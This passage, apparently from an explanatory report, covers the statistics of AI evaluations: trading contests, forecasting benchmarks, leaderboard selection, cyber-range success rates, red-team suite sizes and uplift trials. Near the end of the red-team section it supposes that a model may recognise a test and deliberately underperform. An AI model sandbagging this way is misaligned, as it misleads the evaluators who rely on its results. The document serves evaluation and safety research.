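| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Qwen finished 1.46 standard deviations above the average of the six traders. If all six were equally skilled, the best would typically finish about 1.3 standard deviations above average, with the standard deviation calculated from their own results, so Qwen's result was ordinary for a winner.

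Qwen's profit was also well within the range of luck. A 22.3% gain would be significant only if the standard deviation of a 17-day return were below about 11%, and Qwen's returns were much more volatile than that. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by around 27 October, so Qwen must have lost at least 39% of its account's value in the last eight days or so.

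Ross simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. When the leaders were at their mid-contest peak, random trading did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. If that figure is for a single random trader, at least one of six independent traders would match the best model 47% of the time.

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* notes that only the two Chinese models made a profit and that all four American models lost money. In a random ordering, the two Chinese models would take the top two places one time in 15. That would be weak evidence even if someone had predicted the pattern beforehand. Nof1 was more cautious, writing in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck and that one run could not establish a permanent best model.

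Season 1.5 ran from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens tied to American technology stocks in four parallel contests, each with different rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the contest where models could see their rivals' standings. It gained 12.1% over all four contests, so it averaged only about 4.6% in the other three. A drop like this is common when someone picks out the best of many results. According to Sina, Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026.

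Contest results are better evidence about typical models than about the best one. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If the median model were equally likely to make or lose money in each contest, and the contests were independent, it would make money in two or fewer about 3% of the time. Some of the contests may have covered the same markets at the same time, which would weaken this evidence. Trading fees could also explain the losses, since a trader with no skill should expect to lose the amount of the fees.

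Lengthening a contest helps separate skill from luck, but only slowly. The University of Hong Kong ran a six-week live currency-trading test in 2026, in which Kimi K2.5 earned the highest return. Over six weeks, an annualized Sharpe ratio would still have to exceed 5.8 to be statistically significant. Even a decade of data may not identify skill clearly, since R* for mutual funds over ten years was below one half.

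### Many trades can amount to one bet

Alpha Arena's models made thousands of decisions, one every two or three minutes, but hundreds of those decisions can amount to a single observation. In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude bought Bitcoin and held the position through 443 consecutive evaluations over nearly 16 hours, which produced one profit from one movement in Bitcoin's price.

Separate positions can depend on the same event. Just before that trade closed, Claude was also betting that ether and XRP would rise, and it planned to close the XRP position if Bitcoin fell below $105,000. The three positions totaled about $91,000, in an account worth $12,300. A 1% fall in all three coins would have cost Claude 7.4% of its account.

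If n results have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 positions count as about two. Adding more positions never raises the number above 1/ρ.

Forecasting has the same problem. Suppose a test includes 100 questions on whether different share prices will rise by the same date. A model that is slightly more optimistic than its rivals will beat them on most questions if the market rises and lose on most if it falls. If the differences between two models' scores have a correlation of 0.2 across questions, the 100 questions provide less information than five independent ones. An evaluator can allow for this by grouping questions that depend on the same event and resampling whole groups when calculating confidence intervals.

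### Correcting for every strategy tried

A trader who tests many strategies on past prices and reports the best one has run a contest with only one visible entrant. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, compares the reported ratio with what the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to achieve. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives this benchmark as

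SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of a Sharpe ratio estimate, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. The expression in square brackets approximates the expected highest of N such draws. For six draws it gives 1.30, close to the exact 1.27.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀)√(T − 1)/D)

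where SR is the observed ratio per period and T is the number of periods. D adjusts for lopsided returns and for extreme gains or losses, and is close to 1 when returns follow a normal curve and SR is small. A DSR of 0.95 corresponds to passing a one-tailed 5% test against SR₀ instead of zero.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* counted 545 trials and tested its trading strategies over 139 days. With those numbers, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone (SR₀) is 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far above the ratio of any strategy it tested. Alpha Arena had six traders compete for 17 days. If none of them had any skill, the expected best yearly ratio would be 5.9. A 5% significance test would require a yearly ratio of 9.1 for a single attempt, but about 12 when it allows for six independent attempts.

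N, the number of trials, is the hardest input to establish. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, and acknowledges that selection inflated the figure. Many of those portfolios behaved alike, so treating them as 852 independent trials would set the benchmark too high. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials. No formula can correct for trials that a developer ran but didn't record.

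A low deflated Sharpe ratio does not show how good the selected strategy is. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) instead calculates a confidence interval for that strategy's true Sharpe ratio, adjusted for the fact that it was selected for having the highest observed ratio.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, uses the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

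Giving two forecasters the same questions removes much of the luck. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. Detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 3,300 independent questions each if they answer different questions, but about 660 if they answer the same ones. ForecastBench has about 500 questions in each fortnightly round, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), and they are not all independent. Epoch AI says some come from prediction markets and others from databases, including one of share prices.

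Models released at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's estimated difficulty + average difficulty

Suppose model A scores 0.18 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.20, and model B scores 0.13 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.12. If the reference average is 0.16, their adjusted scores are 0.14 and 0.17. Lower is better, so A ranks higher. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score to an index, 100 × (1 − √score), on which A gets 62.6, B gets 58.8, and an uninformed forecaster gets 50.

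Errors in the difficulty estimates cancel when two models answer the same questions, but not when they answer different ones. This matters most for the comparison with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while current AI systems answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The published intervals for when AI will match superforecasters also understate the uncertainty. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that they cover uncertainty in fitting a straight line, but not the possibility that progress will depart from it.

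The forecasting site Metaculus runs a competing series, FutureEval, which scores AI forecasting bots relative to other entrants on the same questions. In its tournament from January to April 2026, the top ten bots scored between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals averaging about 8.5 points wide. If those are 95% intervals and the bots' errors were independent, two bots' scores would have to differ by about 6 points to be distinguishable, so even first and tenth place, 5.7 points apart, would be too close to separate. Comparing their scores question by question could be more precise.

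### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also hold a hidden contest among its own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Developers could see their variants' scores before choosing which one to release, and the other scores stayed private.

To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right about the noise, since identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer benefits from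 that noise by publishing the better score. With intervals that wide, choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

The two sides also disputed how much a developer could gain from testing many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points expected from the winner's curse if 50 equally good variants received 3,000 votes each. LMArena's figure is therefore the better estimate of the gain from luck, but it is still larger than the 4-point gap between the top two models in mid-November 2026.

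If the variants differ in quality, the developer gains more, and part of the gain is real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. It also said it publishes scores only for publicly released models, to stop developers from reporting their highest test score. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this doesn't address developers who test dozens of models and publish only the highest scorer.

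Variants of one model may give a developer fewer chances to be lucky than their number suggests, because they tend to fail the same questions on a fixed benchmark. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants could require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Chatbot Arena, different users judge each variant on different prompts, so the luck is probably closer to independent. Yang and Chen also found that hidden testing is often a secondary problem. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be significant even if each developer had tested only one model.

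LMArena's strongest argument is that new votes reduce the bias. If a model has an 11-point bias from 3,000 test votes, another 3,000 votes after release will halve it. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena also planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But if the test votes still counted, about 6.6 points of the bias would remain after those 2,000 votes. Calculating the published score only from votes cast after the developer had chosen which model to release would remove this bias completely.

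## What do a few attempts at a dangerous task establish?

A few successful attempts can show that a model can do a dangerous task, but they leave its success rate very uncertain, and a few failures don't show that it can't do the task. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. They often include only a few attempts because each one is long and expensive.

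The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the clearest examples. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10.

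### What ten attempts leave possible

If attempts are independent and all have the same success rate p, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Ten failures in a row therefore have probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time will still fail ten times running in one test out of 20, so ten failures give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 26%. For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 failures without a success.

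Three successes in ten attempts give an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Comparing two such results is harder still. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, chance alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). With the first version on 3, the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 for a significant difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, it would take about 40 attempts from each version to detect the gap with 80% power. The newer version may well be better, and this result is mild evidence that it is, but it doesn't settle the matter.

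### Why the usual error bars fail

Evaluators commonly calculate error bars on a success rate as p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal curve. The approximation is poor with ten results, and the formula fails when every attempt has the same outcome, because p̂(1 − p̂) is then zero. Ten failures would give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though they don't prove that the model can never succeed.

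Wilson's interval avoids this by using the noise that each candidate success rate would produce, instead of the noise implied by the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian alternative starts with a prior for the success rate. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior after k successes in n attempts is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and its middle 95% is a credible interval. The table compares the methods using two-sided 95% intervals, so the exact upper limit for ten failures is 31% instead of 26%.

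| Successes | Normal approximation | Exact | Wilson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–31% | 0–28% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 7–65% | 11–60% | 11–61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 26–88% | 31–83% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100–100% | 74–100% | 76–100% | 75–100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated results, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. With ten questions, an exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77%. Most of the shortfall comes from tests in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong.

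In the simulations, only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage in small samples. The exact interval was wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulations drew true rates from the uniform distribution that it assumes. Wilson's interval did well without that assumption, so it is a good default.

For dangerous tasks, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. After ten failures, a uniform prior leaves a 57% chance that the true success rate is above 5%. That chance falls below 5% if the evaluator instead starts with a 50% chance that the model cannot do the task and otherwise considers every rate equally likely. Both calculations are correct, but an evaluator who reports only one is mostly reporting the prior, so it is better to give the exact upper limit on the success rate as well.

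### An attacker can try again

One completed attack is better evidence of a model's skill than one winning hand is of a poker player's. A weak player can win a hand because the cards are good, so one win is almost no evidence of skill, but a model has to carry out the attack itself. The test that Mythos Preview passed had 32 steps, and the range (a simulated network built for such tests) did not complete any of them for the model. Much of the variation between attempts comes from the model's own random sampling, which leads it to try different approaches in different runs.

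Poker researchers subtract luck because it won't reliably recur, but an attacker can keep trying until they get lucky. If a model has a 5% success rate and attempts are independent, ten runs will all fail 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but 100 runs will produce at least one success 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). An evaluation could easily miss a capability that an attacker who can make more attempts could rely on.

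Evaluators need many attempts to tell which of two models is better at a dangerous task, because the answer depends on the difference between two noisy success rates. But one genuine success is strong evidence that the task can be done at an affordable cost. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this in terms of odds. If an incapable model would appear to succeed with probability ε, for example because of a scoring error, then a success that evaluators have reproduced multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%.

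If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. For 3 successes in 10, the exact interval of 7% to 65% corresponds to between 1.5 and 15 attempts. At $100 an attempt, one success would cost between about $150 and $1,500 on average. This tenfold range makes no practical difference if an attacker would willingly pay $1,500. After ten failures in ten attempts, the cost is much less certain, because the average could be as low as four attempts and has no upper limit.

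Ruling out success at a given budget takes far more attempts than the attacker would make. Suppose an attacker can afford 100 tries and the evaluator wants to show that the chance of even one success is below 5%. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 failures in a row. Few evaluators could afford this for a task that takes hours. (Multiplying the success rates of separate stages needs fewer runs but can be badly biased.)

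A claim that a model solved a task "at least once" also means little without the number of attempts. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's average success rate in one suite of attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another suite, it solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. A model with a 5% success rate on every one of 22 challenges would be expected to solve about one of them with one attempt at each, nine with ten attempts at each, and all 22 with 100. Whether a model can solve a task at least once is still more relevant than its average success rate when an attacker can retry.

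### When retries are not independent

The 99% figure assumes that a failure is no evidence about the next attempt. That may be wrong if the 5% is an average over targets that differ. The table shows three ways to get the same average.

| How a 5% average arises | Chance of no success in 10 tries at one target | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at one target |
|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 5% success rate | 60% | 99% |
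| Half of targets have a 10% rate, half can't be beaten | 67% | 50% |
| One target in 20 falls every time, the rest never | 95% | 5% |

In the last case, an attacker who needs to reach one particular target gains nothing from retrying. But in all three cases, an attacker who will accept any victim can try 100 different targets once each and have a 99% chance of at least one success. Evaluators therefore need to specify which kind of attacker they mean.

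Failures can also change the odds that later attempts succeed. The odds rise if the attacker learns what doesn't work or the agent keeps its notes and partial progress, and fall if a defender notices the attempt and closes the security gap. The ranges AISI used in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a failed step used up only time and tokens.

Dependence between attempts also affects how evaluators should count trials. Kaur considers an expert who sends a model 100 probes, adjusting each one based on the last answer. Together, these probes count as one trial, not 100. Another independent trial would require starting again with a different expert or a new random seed, and carrying nothing over.

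### Ten runs on one task are not ten tasks

As with benchmark questions, repeating one task reveals little about how a model would do on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the two sources of noise. Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one K times. The variance of the average score is

Var = (V_task + V_repeat/K) / n

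Here V_task is how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and V_repeat is the average variance between repeats of the same task.

In Miller's example, true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V_task 1/12 and V_repeat 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but even unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds. The table applies the same numbers to four designs.

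| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 10 runs | 10 | 32 |
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | 16 |
| 70 tasks, 5 runs each | 350 | 4.1 |
| 350 tasks, 1 run each | 350 | 2.7 |

Ten runs on one task provide about as much information as single runs on two or three tasks. AISI used the third design in July 2026 to compare open and closed models on narrow cyber tasks. Treating its 350 runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.7 points, which is too small.

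Repeats are still worthwhile for dangerous capabilities, because if a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a single run will usually miss it. The best split between more tasks and more repeats depends on whether the evaluator cares more about the average or the exceptions. Lowering the model's sampling temperature so that runs agree is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller shows that it can turn variation between repeats into variation between tasks. It also changes the model's behaviour. A model that always gave its most probable answer might never show something it would otherwise do 5% of the time.

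Tasks can come in related groups. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions cover 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled. Cyber tasks that involve the same software or technique probably have a similar problem, so evaluators should count the groups as well as the tasks.

### Comparing models across a few tasks

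Giving two models the same tasks makes a comparison more precise, as it does in forecasting. Suppose an evaluator runs each model five times on each of 70 tasks, the models' true success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, and both rates vary as in Miller's example. The models would then have to differ by about 9 points for the result to be significant, compared with 11 if the evaluator ignored the pairing. Pairing can't remove the noise between repeats, because the models sample their outputs independently.

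A small number of tasks also limits how strong the evidence can be. A paired permutation test compares the observed score differences with those expected if chance had decided which model came out ahead on each task. With n tasks, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of wins. If one model wins every time, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.06 for five tasks and 0.03 for six. Fewer than six tasks therefore cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level on this test, no matter how many runs each task gets. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes free software that runs this test, computes exact intervals and corrects for grouped tasks.

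Hierarchical models combine all these layers in one analysis. A simple version sets

log-odds of success = model's average + task's effect

and assumes that the task effects follow a normal curve whose spread comes from the data. Evaluators can add further layers, such as task groups. Each task's estimate then draws partly on the results from other tasks, as a newcomer's rating draws on the rest of the field. The UK AI Security Institute released a tool for this kind of analysis, HiBayES, in 2025.

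How much the results on other tasks should affect the estimate for one task depends on how much success rates vary between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of runs across a large suite but fails all five runs on one task. If success rates in the suite follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution, most lie between 20% and 93%, and the estimate for the failed task is (3 + 0)/(5 + 5) = 30%. If the model can do each task either nearly every time or hardly ever, the suite might instead follow a Beta(0.3, 0.2) distribution, which has the same average. The estimate is then 0.3/5.5, or about 5%. An evaluator can tell these cases apart using the results from a large suite. With only two or three tasks, the evaluator has to assume how much success rates vary, and the estimate depends largely on that assumption.

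AISI uses a related method, hierarchical resampling, when it estimates how long a task a model can complete. It redraws the tasks at random, then the runs within each task, and repeats this 1,000 times to measure how much the estimate varies. The weak point is that only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If those six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the result would still be compatible with the model being able to do only 61% of such tasks. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could raise or lower its estimates, which exclude the cyber ranges because AISI had only two ranges at the time.

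### The cyber ranges, from April to December 2026

The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with the attacker already inside. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added results from a much harder range. The table shows exact 95% intervals.

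| Reported | Model | Range | Successes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
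| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The April result established that a model could complete The Last Ones, which no model had done before. It was weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals. Mythos Preview succeeded three times, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, failed in all ten of its runs, but the p-value for that difference is 0.21. Some other models had only five runs at the full token budget. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, so one of those models might have been able to complete the range too.

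AISI also counted the steps each model completed, and this gap was more informative. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's chart shows a band around each average, from the worst run to the best. Unlike a confidence interval, this band tends to widen as runs are added. If results follow a normal curve, the band for ten runs is on average about a third wider than the band for five.

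In May, AISI described the newer version of Mythos Preview as stronger. The results from either range alone are not convincing evidence of this. The rise from 3 to 6 completions in ten attempts on The Last Ones has a p-value of 0.37. The earlier version had not completed Cooling Tower, and if it also made ten attempts there, the rise from 0 to 3 has a p-value of 0.21. But both changes are in the same direction, and an exact test that combines them gives a p-value of 0.07. AISI's description is reasonable, though these 40 runs would not quite prove it.

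AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a different kind of test, Zero Energy, which used an enterprise network that took five months to build. The network's designers considered likely threats, put it through a security review and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

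GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. Leaving that run out is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the model's actions. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of GPT-6 Astra's interval from 72% to 62%.

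GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and even if Sol had failed only twice, the comparison would give a p-value of 0.01. The difference between the two models on this range is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but it applies to the conditions that AISI used. Thesis9 notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

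Both Astra models have the maximum success rate, so cost and time are better measures of the difference between them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Because that run was the fastest of 12, it is a poor guide to what a typical run would take.

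The gap between the medians could be luck if the times vary enough. The fastest run, which took about a third of the median time, gives a rough estimate of that variation. If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, the fastest of 12 runs should be about 1.6 standard deviations below the middle. The gap is then about three standard errors, assuming GPT-6 Astra's times varied as much, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably faster on this range. The individual times would allow a better check, because with 12 runs the third-fastest and third-slowest times form a 96% confidence interval for the median, however the times are distributed.

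The run counts are also enough to settle the question about affordable cost, at least for Zero Energy. At a success rate of 74%, the bottom of the interval, at least one of two attempts would succeed 93% of the time. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for cyber risk. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Showing that a model can do this takes far fewer runs than measuring its success rate accurately.

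Twelve runs can't establish how the models would do on other hardened networks, because the sample includes only one network. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. It had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding. According to Thesis9, a configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The mistake was part of the range, so the 23 successes can't be used to measure how much it helped, and neither could another hundred runs on the same set-up. AISI plans to change the set-up so that one version starts outside the network and another starts inside.

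Other limits may make the results understate the models' skill. The models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing one range doesn't show the upper limit of what a model can do. Comparisons over time are also less precise than they look from the run counts, because AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. The best evidence of rapid progress is therefore the contrast between Sol and the Astra models on the same range, since the change from 3 in 10 in April to 12 in 12 in December involves different tests as well as different models.

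### Red-team suites and rare harms

Tests of how often a model gives harmful answers can use hundreds or thousands of prompts, but the events they look for may be much rarer. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model halves the rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that detecting this with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts for each model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. The one-sided figure comes from

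n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005²

The evaluator needs thousands of prompts because few of them produce harmful answers. With 3,679 prompts per model, the evaluator should expect only about 37 harmful answers from the old model and 18 from the new one.

Existing suites are much smaller. At these harm rates, the power is 19% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 23% for AdvBench, which has 520. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's analysis, SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions and reaches 59%, although it tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions instead of trying to elicit harm. When the harm rate is 8%, half of the eight suites are large enough to detect a drop to 4%.

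Kaur's calculation assumes that the two sets of results are independent. Giving both models the same prompts could considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new model gives harmful answers only to prompts that the old one also answered harmfully. Five prompts on which the models differ are then enough for a significant one-sided result. Getting at least five such differences 80% of the time would still take about 1,350 prompts, more than twice as many as AdvBench contains.

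Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models. If a model gave no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate would be 0.57%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
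| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a choice between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. But one harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. Both results look good for the model, so the comparison is less surprising than Kaur's description suggests. It also concerns only the average rate, and a low average is not very reassuring if one harmful answer contains something truly dangerous.

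Even these sample sizes assume that prompts are independent, but many suites contain several versions of the same request. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Published results can also fail to separate prompts from repeated samples. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harm per response, which is the rate users would experience because they receive responses one at a time.

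For very rare harms, a more skilful test may help more than a larger one. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign's success rates are invented. To measure real ones, evaluators need to try the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the red team can't elicit the capability from that model, its failure with a new model is little evidence of safety. Even a good control can mislead if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

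## Can a small trial show that AI helps people do dangerous work?

A small trial can detect a very large benefit from AI but will usually miss a moderate one, because people differ so much in what they can do without AI. Evaluators run these experiments, called uplift trials, because a model that answers hard questions well may still be of little use to someone who can't judge its answers or put them into practice.

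### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance and in their access to AI. The group without AI, called the control group, normally has the internet. Anthropic explains that the useful comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative. Ideally, the graders don't know who had AI.

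The result applies only to the model, people and task tested, and to the alternative the model was compared with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming all four instead of calling the experiment a "human uplift study". A capable model can produce little uplift if the participants are bad at using it. Uplift also looks smaller if the control group gets AI help. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, this can happen because search engines include AI features or because participants break the rules to earn a bonus.

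### Ten people per group or seventy-five

Suppose graders score each person's work from 0 to 100, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and AI raises everyone's score by 10 points. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/n).

| | 10 per group | 75 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference (points) | 8.9 | 3.3 |
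| Power to detect the 10-point benefit | 20% | 86% |
| Chance that the AI group scores lower | 13% | 0.1% |
| Benefit needed for 80% power (points) | 25 | 9 |

The smaller trial therefore misses a real 10-point benefit four times out of five. If it finds a significant difference, that difference will be at least 17.5 points, well above the true benefit.

Much of the noise comes from who ends up in which group. If half of 20 recruits have relevant experience, random assignment will split the experienced ones 7 to 3 or more unevenly 18% of the time. With 150 recruits, a split that uneven almost never happens. Recruiting only similar people would reduce this noise, but the result would then apply to fewer kinds of people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with five people per group, notes that a varied group is desirable but may require a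 sample too large to be feasible.

### The Claude Opus 4 planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small uplift trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

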